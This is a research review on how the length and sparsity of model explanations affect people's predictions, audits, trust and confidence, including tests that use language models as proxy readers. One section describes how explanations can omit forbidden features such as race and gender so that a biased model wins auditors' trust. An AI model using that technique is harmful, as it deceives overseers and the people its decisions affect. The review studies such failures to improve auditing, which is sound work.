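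Simplifying the shape of each feature's effect can also make an explanation easier, even without dropping features. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight, then adds up the heights of the curves. A curve can show, for example, that extra income helps an applicant a lot at first and then hardly at all. But a reader has to follow the shape of each curve, so two explanations with the same number of features can require very different amounts of work.

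Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, developed a method that falls between a GAM and a sparse weighted sum. They rate the sparse sum lowest for both cognitive load and accuracy, and the full GAM highest for both. They rate their own explanations as accurate as the full GAM, with a lower load. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, a feature from their own university, they measured load by counting visual chunks in the charts and calibrating the counts against how long people took to read them. They then compared the three kinds of explanation in a controlled user study, which also measured how well people remembered the explanations and could apply them to new cases. The feature reports that the method reduced load.

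The sparse sum gives up accuracy to save effort, while simplifying curves may save effort with little loss of accuracy. A designer who only chooses between a short and a complete list of features would miss that second option. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea by measuring properties of the curves, such as the number of peaks and troughs, and comparing them with how demanding 57 participants found the plots.

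A curve can be easy to read and still lead to a wrong prediction, so a study has to measure both perceived effort and accuracy. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) measured the mental load, performance and time taken of 271 prospective physicians. The study compared types of explanation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### Showing the top few features

Attribution methods usually rank the features, and a designer then decides how many to show. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) varied this number. Its 796 participants had to pick the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb rental prices, using explanations of both. Each person did this ten times, with the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features.

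The number of features had no clear effect (an estimate of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06). If this estimate is the change in log-odds for each extra feature, the interval means that going from one feature to 19 could move someone from 50% correct to anywhere between 37% and 75%.

The explanations also gave people little help. Participants who saw random weights were right 54.8% of the time, and those who saw weights from the three real methods scored 50.9%, 54.2% and 61.6%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful information picked the model with the smaller displayed error, a choice that was correct for five of the ten items in one dataset and six in the other. If the attributions hardly helped with this task, changing the number of features couldn't make much difference. Choosing the better of two models also isn't forward simulation, so the result doesn't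 contradict the apartment experiments.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested forward simulation by having 173 participants predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. Participants then edited the review to make the model less confident in its decision. In the training rounds, they saw the model's response to every edit, and some also saw highlighted words. The test rounds had no highlighting.

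One of the models was BERT, a neural network that processes text. Two groups saw highlights from popular attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients. The researchers also trained a much simpler weighted sum to imitate BERT, and it matched BERT's decisions on 88.2% of a large set of reviews. Another group saw highlights based on the sum's weights, and one more group saw those highlights plus a list of the 40 words with the largest weights.

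| Help during training | Correct predictions | Test reviews on which participants reversed BERT's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the simple model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Those highlights and 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions. In a separate test where the model was a weighted sum, seeing its actual weights didn't significantly improve them either (54.5% correct with the weights, 53.1% without). But the group with the list of 40 words reversed BERT's decision on significantly more test reviews than the group without help.

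A list of 40 words covers very little of what BERT can respond to, yet it helped people change the model's output, so a sparse explanation of a complex model can be useful. Changing the output takes only a few words that push it in the right direction, but predicting it requires a person to judge how all the words in a review balance out, and the list didn't help with that. The group that did best at editing saw the list in addition to the highlights, so it had the most information of any group.

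### What people like

Asking people which explanations they prefer might be an easier way to choose the length of an explanation. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, showed respondents pairs of explanations and asked which one the customer in a short story would prefer. The explanations had three or six features, and also differed in format and in how specific the features were.

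In the first study, with 216 respondents, people preferred explanations with six features. Given two explanations that differed only in length, an average respondent was estimated to choose the longer one about 66% of the time for an online advertisement and 72% of the time for a refused loan. In the second study, 960 respondents considered large and small loans that a bank had either granted or refused. They preferred six features in every case except the refusal of a small loan, where the difference wasn't significant.

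These preferences seem to conflict with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a refused applicant. But Ramon and colleagues measured only what people chose, and did not ask them to use an explanation to predict a decision or improve an application. People may value six reasons because they look more thorough.

People gave longer explanations lower ratings, however, when they had to work with them first. Narayanan and colleagues had participants rate the rules from 1 to 10 after each question, and eight extra lines lowered the rating by 1.3 to 1.5 points. In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants rated longer sets of rules about 0.4 points harder to use on a five-point scale. Lage and colleagues warn that online workers may rate quick tasks favourably because finishing sooner raises their hourly pay.

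People's confidence in a model also isn't a reliable guide to how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the predictions of a model with two visible weights than in those of a model with eight hidden ones (0.25 points on a five-point scale, p < 0.001), yet they followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

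Longer explanations can also lead people to trust a system too much. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan in which overly detailed explanations from a medical decision system increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. They also cite a small qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how a recommendation system worked. A preference for detail may therefore be well founded in some cases and misleading in others, and the only way to find out is to test what people can do with the explanation.

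## Tasks that need the complete explanation

Whether a designer can safely leave a feature out depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. A clerk who predicts the bank's decisions loses very little if a small weight is missing, but that weight may be the only one that matters to someone checking whether the bank uses gender.

### A small weight on a forbidden feature

Suppose the bank's model has an eleventh feature, gender, which the bank must not use. The feature is 1 for men and −1 for women, and its weight is 0.05. A top-two explanation gives the weights of debt ratio (−1.2) and income (0.9) and sets all other weights, including gender's, to zero.

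If the features are independent and the ten other than gender follow a normal distribution, a reader who uses the two listed weights correctly agrees with the model on about 88% of applicants. Removing gender from the model would change this figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even for a reader who used the other ten features perfectly, ignoring gender would lower agreement by only 1.2 percentage points. For the clerk whose arithmetic errors have a variance of 0.09 per feature, using gender would add far more error than it removed, because its squared weight is only 0.0025.

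An auditor can't use the same explanation to tell whether the model uses gender, because it would list the same two weights either way. Reading explanations of a thousand other decisions wouldn't help, since gender is never in the top two, and neither would unlimited attention. In the study by Nofshin and colleagues, both simulated users did little better than guessing at this task with a two-weight list.

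The weight still changes some decisions. Two applicants who differ only in gender have totals 0.1 apart, so they get different decisions if their other features add up to between −0.05 and 0.05. About 2.5% of applicants fall in that range, or 2,500 people if the bank receives 100,000 applications.

Testing auditors on single decisions could hide this failure. An auditor who always answered that gender made no difference would be right for 97.5% of applicants without detecting anything.

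An auditor who knows which feature to check needs only one line added to a simple explanation, as long as the designer shows that feature's weight however small it is. The auditor needs the complete list when they don't know which features to check, for example because a postcode or a first name could stand in for race.

### Hiding race and gender from law students

Correlated features make an omission harder to detect. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) describes a simple case with two features, one forbidden and one permitted, that always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the permitted one, so the explanation matches the model's output on every input. A test that only measures this match would miss the omission.

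To measure the effect on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted, and produced three explanations of it.

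Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
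| Explanation with only the two wanted facts of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the effect is very large. If 9.1% and 70% mean 1 of 11 students and 7 of 10, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred experiments. The students had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani left out race and gender on purpose, and they didn't compare short explanations with long ones. But a method that keeps only the largest weights can drop a forbidden feature by accident, and readers can't tell an accidental omission from a deliberate one. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out such omissions, since all three explanations matched at least 97% of the model's decisions.

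### Understanding a music recommender

People who want to understand how a system works may also need to know more than its few largest influences. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied this with a program that recommended songs. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it describes. Describing a complicated model with simpler rules reduces soundness, while covering only some of the model's reasoning reduces completeness.

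The program started from five artists that the participant had named. It searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 with the most similar taste, found other artists they played, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, received one of four sets of explanations on paper:

| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Program's confidence |
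|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium / medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No | Yes |
| High / low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low / high | One tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Participants listened to up to eight songs, said after each one why they thought the program had chosen it, and answered questions at the end. The researchers subtracted each person's incorrect statements from their correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

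Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the soundest and most complete explanations. Most people who used the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise. The two groups with highly complete explanations more often mentioned features that the program used (5.5 times per person, against 4.3 in the other groups) and less often mentioned features it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3).

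The kind of extra information seems to have mattered more than the amount. Half of the participants who correctly described how the program chose artists referred to the overview, which explained steps that a list of features couldn't. But only two people ever mentioned the program's confidence. All four groups had the full list of features the program could use, so the study didn't test leaving any out.

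High soundness without completeness produced some of the worst scores. People who saw the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the difficult sheets drew attention away from the overview. High-soundness participants looked at it 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 for the low-soundness group. But half of the high-soundness participants never received the overview. If the average counts them as zero, the other half looked at it 1.6 times on average, slightly more often than the low-soundness group.

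The study had four or five people per group, so its evidence for an effect is only suggestive. The scoring may also have favoured more complete explanations, because people who had read about more parts of the program had more correct things to say.

### Why brevity helped with apartments but not with music

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the apartment experiments, in which people predicted a model's output better when it had two weights than when it had eight. Each extra weight gave those people more arithmetic to get wrong. The music listeners only had to describe how the program worked, not predict its recommendations. Another sheet gave them more to read but didn't make what they already knew harder to use.

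They also had more time. They could study the explanations while each song played, whereas one screen in the alien study suggested 13 seconds per patient.

Repeated use can also justify a longer explanation if the reader has to learn it only once. If an overview takes ten minutes to learn and then saves five seconds per decision, the reader recovers the learning time after 120 decisions. A clerk who handles 40 applications a day would reach that point in three days, but someone who makes only 30 decisions never would. A list of weights for each applicant doesn't have this advantage, because the clerk has to read a new one every time.

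### One change or several

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have led to a different output, such as a higher income that would have turned a loan refusal into an approval. The explanation is sparse if it changes few features, and designers often assume that sparser is better. For example, *FCx* (2026), a method for generating such explanations, aims to change as few features as possible to make the result easier to interpret.

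Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and found that this assumption rested mainly on intuition. Most researchers didn't specify an ideal number of changes, and those who did proposed anything from one or two to between 8 and 30. The user studies that found a general benefit from counterfactuals changed only one feature, so they couldn't show whether changing one was better than changing two.

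A group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests. According to Keane and colleagues, people in these studies rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), from the same group, had 164 participants evaluate explanations and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive.

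One change isn't always best, perhaps because the result also needs to be coherent. In *Capturing Users' Reality*, a later paper from the group, Förster, Hühn and colleagues want the changes to be few and small, but they also want the resulting situation to be realistic. Their example of an unrealistic one is a teenager who has already worked full-time for ten years. Changing a single feature can easily create such a combination if other features normally change with it. People may also expect several causes because everyday events often have them, as the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests.

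Another possible reason is that several small changes can be easier to make than one large one. The clerk's next applicant has a total of −0.65 with the original ten features and needs one just above zero. The table shows the changes that would bring the total to zero, using the combination with the smallest sum of squares for two and ten features.

| Features changed | Sizes of the changes, added up | Sum of their squares |
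|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Debt ratio and income | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| All ten | 0.91 | 0.16 |

If effort is proportional to the size of a change, changing only the debt ratio takes the least effort. If effort grows with the square of the change, changing two features takes 36% less effort than changing one, and changing the other eight as well saves little more.

The effort also depends on the person. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, first had 20 people choose between two ways of getting a rejected loan approved. The participants chose the sparser option about 69% of the time, so people may well value sparsity, but sparsity doesn't explain many of their choices.

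In a second study, with 41 people, the researchers used each person's earlier choices to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. Participants then chose between an option that was easy by this estimate and one that required the smallest changes overall, and they picked the easier one 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One participant wouldn't accept any plan that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

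Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Seven standard measures, including the number of changed features, generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also used rank correlations, which can be near zero if people prefer two or three changes to either fewer or more. Its results are therefore compatible with the finding from Ulm.

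All these studies measured what people liked or would choose, not whether they could carry out the advice successfully. To carry it out, an applicant may need to know about features that the explanation leaves unchanged. If the clerk's applicant raises their income value by 0.75, the total rises to 0.025 and the bank approves them. But if they do it by changing jobs and their value for years in job falls by 1, the total drops to −0.175 and the bank refuses them again. The applicant could not have foreseen this from an explanation that mentioned only income.

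### Giving readers more without more work

A designer who wants to include more features can let the computer do some of the arithmetic. If the screen shows each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, a clerk using ten features needs 10 operations instead of 20. If it also shows the total, the clerk only has to compare that total with zero, and all ten lines can stay visible for an auditor. None of the studies described so far tested this by giving people the same weights with and without the arithmetic.

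Grouping features, as in the single total for credit history, also saves arithmetic, but it can hide what an auditor is looking for. If the applicant is a woman, gender contributes −0.05 and years at address contributes +0.05, so a group called "personal details" would total zero.

For tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, propose grouping features into typical patterns called prototypical parts. For a bank, one such part might be a low income combined with a high debt ratio and recent late payments. A reader would recognise the pattern as one unit, compare the applicant with it, and look at individual features only if something seemed wrong.

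Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that this would reduce mental effort, and they cite research in which people preferred example-based explanations for images, text and audio. But they present no new method or user test, and they say nobody has yet successfully extracted such parts from tabular data. Readers might also find it hard to judge how closely an applicant has to match a pattern before the bank refuses them.

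Another option is to start with a short explanation and provide more detail on request. Kulesza and colleagues suggest offering their overview this way, but they handed it out at the start of their study, so they didn't test the idea. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with 70% or more of those who saw a fixed explanation without race and gender. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and these students had already taken part in the survey about which facts a model should ignore, so they probably knew what to ask. Readers who don't suspect a problem may never request the detail that would reveal it.

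### Adding detail in steps

The largest test of these ideas comes from Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, who explained a model of house prices. Their incremental explanation has a base list of weights for typical houses and a few additions for unusual ones:

$$\text{estimated price} = \sum_{r} (w_r + u\,\Delta w_r)\, x_r$$

Here $w_r$ is the base weight of feature $r$, $\Delta w_r$ is the addition, and $u$ is 1 for houses with at least 2,500 square feet of living area and 0 for smaller ones. In one example, each extra thousand square feet adds \$95,000 to the price of a smaller house. For larger houses the addition is \$120,000, so each extra thousand square feet adds \$215,000. The method penalises the absolute size of the additions, which pushes many of them to zero, so there is less to remember.

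Bo and colleagues compared this with three other explanations, all using the same four features and a constant. The table shows how far, on average, each explanation's estimates were from the model's predictions, before any people were involved.

| Explanation | Average gap |
|---|---|
| One list for all houses | \$68,400 |
| Separate lists for smaller and larger houses | \$48,500 |
| Base list with additions | \$53,800 |
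| A different list for each house | \$32,400 |

In the main study, 160 people each saw one type of explanation and predicted the model's price for 30 houses. For each house, they guessed first without the explanation and then with it, and then saw the correct answer. Without the explanation, people who had learned the single list were off by \$270,100 on average, compared with \$172,600 for the other three groups combined. With it, they were off by \$145,100, compared with \$66,000 for the other groups.

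The shortest explanation therefore led to the worst predictions. In the apartment experiments, the short list did not reduce accuracy, but here a single list was less faithful to the model, and people could use the extra weights well enough to benefit. But the screen helped them by calculating the explanation's estimate, and when it hid the weights, it let them enter their own and see the result. The study took a median of 96 minutes, and another 336 people failed the screening questions. People in a hurry, or less able to use the weights, might have gained less.

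People who learned the incremental format, a base list with additions, were about as accurate as those who learned the separate lists, but faster. They and the people who learned the single list took an average of 46.8 seconds per prediction without the explanation, compared with 55.7 seconds for the other two groups. The incremental group didn't remember the weights significantly better than the group with separate lists, and the four groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found their explanations.

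The same approach could let a bank's clerk learn one set of weights for most applicants and a few adjustments for the rest. But the penalty that limits the number of adjustments can also remove small ones. If the bank used gender only slightly, and only for unusual applicants, an auditor would still need the explanation to list gender separately.

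## Language models as test readers of explanations

Human experiments on explanations are slow and expensive, so many researchers test explanations on proxy users first. Language models are now a common choice because they can read the same written explanations that people would.

But testing explanations on a proxy user without a cognitive budget can favour the wrong length. Model A, for example, has three larger weights and seven small ones. The error-prone reader described earlier predicts its decisions slightly better from the three larger weights than from all ten. A program that never makes an arithmetic mistake does nine points better with all ten, so a test on the program would favour the complete list.

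### Screening explanations with trained models

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a general method for replacing people in early tests in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. For each type of explanation, they train a separate machine-learning model on what a participant would see, such as a case and its feature attribution, together with the correct answer. They then test the model on new cases. A high score means the material contains enough information to answer the question.

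They compared these scores with people's scores on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results from *Evaluating Explainable AI*. The second asked whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The third asked whether a model's training data contained a flaw. The flaw was that some people's real ages had been replaced with the average age. For the second and third tasks, the researchers recruited 20 people per type of explanation. In the table, LIME and SHAP are attribution methods, and Anchors gives an if–then rule.

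| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Flaw in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
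| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The explanations that gave the trained model a large advantage also helped people most. Small differences in the model's performance predicted human results less reliably. For example, when one feature increased, the trained model did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, but not significantly. The trained models also scored up to 36 points higher than people. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide which explanations to test on people, not to replace the human study, because it leaves out human factors such as cognitive biases.

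All these comparisons are between methods, so they don't show whether a trained model would rank a short and a long version of the same explanation as people would. In the data-flaw task, though, the trained model's accuracy with SHAP rose from 63.2% when it saw one case and its explanation to 84% with ten cases, 99.8% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Nobody could read 1,000 explanations one by one, so the researchers gave people scatter plots that combined them. The model's accuracy showed that the explanations contained the necessary information, but the researchers had to work out for themselves how to make it readable.

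### Naming one to three sentences

A language model doesn't need special training for each type of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the proxy user was GPT-5-mini, which predicted how three smaller language models would answer questions about a passage. The researchers made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. GPT-5-mini saw the passage and a smaller model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and then predicted the smaller model's answer to the other question.

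Some explanations named the parts of the passage that an attribution method had ranked highest. Naming the top sentence raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the smaller model's answer by 13.8 percentage points, on average across the three models. Naming the top three sentences raised it by 16.9 points. Naming individual words hardly helped, however many the explanation listed. Combining sentences with their most important words raised it by about eight points, whether the explanation included one, two or three of each.

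So even GPT-5-mini didn't always benefit from a longer explanation. It already had the whole passage, so a third sentence only pointed to text it had been given. The score didn't account for any effort needed to use that sentence, whereas a person would have to find it in the passage and work out why it mattered. The researchers leave open how closely their results match human thinking.

The largest gains, 18 to 24 points, came from showing GPT-5-mini the smaller model's own step-by-step reasoning. But Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two smaller models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. A proxy user can score well by treating an explanation as a hint about the right answer.

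### Predicting the output without the explanation

A language model may be able to predict another model's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier had labelled half of the test texts wrongly, so a language model that always gave the correct label would match it only 50% of the time.

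Given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, the proxy user matched the classifier's labels more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier's correct labels could account for at most 50 of those percentage points. The other 20 must come from its mistakes, so the proxy user reproduced at least 40% of the mistakes without any information about the classifier. Presumably the same ambiguous texts were difficult for both.

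Adding explanations then improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models tested, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The content of the explanations sometimes made little difference. For one set of biographies, one explanation method linked dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

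Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models were probably solving the classification task themselves, though they don't claim that the explanations had no effect. This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between short and long explanations, because a reader that doesn't use an explanation can't be overloaded by it. If a proxy user scores the same with two features as with twenty, the extra eighteen may be harmless, or the proxy user may not be using any of them.

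Hiding the names of the labels can still leave the test flawed. If the labels are "Class 0" and "Class 1", the proxy user has to learn what they mean from examples and explanations. To test this, the researchers wrote deliberately uninformative explanations that just named the class, for instance by linking Class 0 with "surgeon". These beat every real method, although they contained nothing about how the classifier worked. A flawed test can therefore favour a very short explanation that gives away the label, as well as a very long one.

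Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes and always including, as a baseline, an explanation that only reveals the label. If a real method can't beat this baseline, the test gives no evidence that the method explains anything.

Even a well-designed test of this kind measures something narrower than usefulness to people. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines an explanation's utility as whether it helps users achieve their goal, separate from whether they find it understandable and whether it reflects what the model did. A proxy user's score measures how much an explanation helps one program make predictions, and it is evidence of utility only if people can use the explanation in roughly the same way.

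### An audit with one to five internal features

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. Their explanations came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to represent another model's internal activity with many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units features, but an SAE feature is a pattern inside the model, such as one that becomes active when the text contains insults, not an input such as an applicant's income.

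They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic comments. For each test, they randomly chose one of the two to continue a text. The proxy user, Qwen3-14B, was given the text and its continuation and had to classify the model as toxic or non-toxic. It did this both without an explanation and with descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features. Qwen3-14B had also written these descriptions, in one or two sentences each, from texts that activated each feature.

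The researchers also used their value-of-information framework to estimate how well an ideal agent could do with each explanation.

| SAE features shown | Information available to the ideal agent | Gain in Qwen3-14B's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | More | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | Close to the maximum | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | About the same as with 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
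| 5 | About the same as with 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With three features, the ideal agent was already within about 4% of the largest possible gain. Qwen3-14B kept improving up to five features, where it gave only four more correct answers per 100 than it did without an explanation. The increases from three to four features and from four to five could each be due to chance, but the total increase from three to five probably isn't, since it is nearly three times its standard error if the estimates are independent.

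Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B didn't extract all the information available to it. That could also explain why it benefited from features that gave the ideal agent almost no new information, since repetition helps a reader who misses things. Suppose that each description contains the same clue, and a reader notices it in any one description 30% of the time. The ideal agent needs only one description, but this reader finds the clue 66% of the time with three and 83% with five.

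The opposite happens in the noise model, where every item adds error and a redundant one can only do harm. A reader who overlooks things needs a longer explanation, while one who makes arithmetic mistakes needs a shorter one. Knowing that a reader underuses information therefore isn't enough to choose a length.

The audit doesn't show that repetition caused the gain. A longer list of descriptions may have made Qwen3-14B more likely to call a model toxic. If it had previously called too few models toxic, its accuracy would rise even if it used the evidence no better. Comparing its false alarms with its missed cases would help separate these possibilities.

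The levelling off at three features is also an estimate. To avoid overfitting, the researchers sorted similar explanations into groups before calculating the ideal agent's score, and they considered at most 100 groups. If a fourth feature added only fine distinctions, the grouping could have hidden them.

Only the prompt with SAE features told Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, so the gains over no explanation could also be partly due to that wording. The gain was 0.00 with one feature, though, which suggests that any such effect was small. The wording doesn't affect comparisons between different numbers of features, because those prompts were otherwise the same.

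These results are not evidence about people, because no people took part. They are easy to mistake for human results because Guo and colleagues list them under "behavioral value", their term for an explanation's effect on human decision-makers. Qwen3-14B could process all five descriptions, five to ten sentences in total, without its score dropping, but a person with a queue of cases might skim or stop early. The descriptions were also the model's own, so they may have suited it better than they would suit other readers.

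### A proxy user that has to act

One way to make a proxy user more realistic is to give it a task that takes longer when the explanation is poor. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, using directions for finding treasure on a map. The writer could see the whole map, but the reader could see only the nearby squares.

A language model translated each message into a rough plan of which moves to prefer and which areas to head for. A planning program, which also had information about only the nearby squares, then followed the plan. If the program got stuck, the language model translated the message again. A message scored well if the program reached the treasure reliably, by a short path, and with few new translations.

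The researchers checked these scores in four human experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages for 24 maps, and the researchers used the program's scores to sort them into good, medium and bad. Another 50 people rated a selection of the messages. A further 150 searched for the treasure with a message, and 50 searched without one. Messages shortened people's paths by 7.7 steps on average. Among people who had a message, each increase in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened the path by about 3.7 steps. People also rated the good messages as more helpful.

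Once the researchers had adjusted for the program's score, a message's word count was only very weakly related to how helpful people found it. The language model had trouble both with messages the researchers classed as overcomplicated, which averaged 38 words, and with those they classed as too compressed, which averaged six. The average for all 1,200 messages was 21 words.

People wrote more when the map had many corridors and dead ends (a correlation of 0.73), but not when the treasure was further away. A wrong turn does more harm on such a map, so extra detail is more useful. The same reasoning could apply to the bank's clerk, who might need a longer explanation for applicants close to the line between approval and refusal.

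This proxy user passed a better test than most, because its scores predicted both what people did and what they liked. It is limited mainly by what it can see of the map, not by how much it can read. Its score penalizes a message for the trouble it causes later, but not for being long to read. To use the same approach for a list of weights, researchers would need to add a penalty for each multiplication.

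### Editable memory

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) builds limits into the simulated reader. It simulates a person using a desktop computer. The simulated person has separate components for attention, memory, goals and actions, most of them run by a language model. Working memory has a limited capacity, and researchers can edit the contents of both working and long-term memory. In one demonstration, the simulated user needed six attempts to open a file manager in an unfamiliar row of icons, but only one after the researchers added knowledge of the icons to its memory.

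Chi and colleagues tested the design against human behaviour by having it predict 1,208 recorded actions from 100 tasks. It predicted 59.8% of them exactly, compared with 53.7% for a language model that was only told to act like a user.

That improvement doesn't show that the memory limit was realistic. In a follow-up test, the researchers cleared working memory before every step, and accuracy didn't change significantly (57.3% to 56.9%). The simulated user could still see up to two earlier screenshots and actions, so it may not have needed its memory much. Its long-term memory was empty in both conditions, but that doesn't make a simulated user ignorant, because the language model still has everything it learned in training.

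Among 42 people, those who felt more rushed during a task switched less between mouse and keyboard. The simulated user showed no significant link, and its estimate pointed in the opposite direction. A simulated user can therefore predict many individual actions correctly and still respond to time pressure differently from a person.

### Checking that the limits are human

A proxy user that helps choose an explanation's length should respond to length as people do. The apartment experiments already provide a test of this. People predicted the model's output better with two visible weights than with none, and worse with eight than with none. A language model that does the arithmetic correctly would be accurate with either two or eight weights, so it would fail this test.

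Researchers could set the proxy user's error rate using data from half the participants and test it on the other half. They would then need to test an explanation length they hadn't used for fitting, such as five weights, because a model with an adjustable error rate can easily match two known results. The proxy user would also have to match the effect of a deadline, which may change how many features people use as well as how many mistakes they make.

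Researchers could test whether the proxy user uses the explanation at all by swapping in an explanation of a model with very different weights. If the predictions stay the same, they don't depend on the explanation, and the results can't help anyone choose between a short and a long list.

### Longer answers and confidence

A score based only on correct predictions also doesn't measure how an explanation affects a reader's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with explanations that language models gave for their own answers. In one set of experiments, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

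The researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the language model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, people gave the correct answer the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no reasons, where guessing would give 50%. The data moderately favour no difference between the two.

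This matches the results for horse-race handicappers and sports fans, whose confidence also rose faster than their accuracy. But the explanations here argued for an answer and didn't list the features behind it. The participants also judged whether the answer was correct, which isn't forward simulation, so a clerk who gets a longer list of weights might react differently.

The design also made the task unusually hard because the researchers assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to the language model's actual confidence. The part of the text that influenced people most therefore gave them no useful information. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with the models' ordinary explanations.
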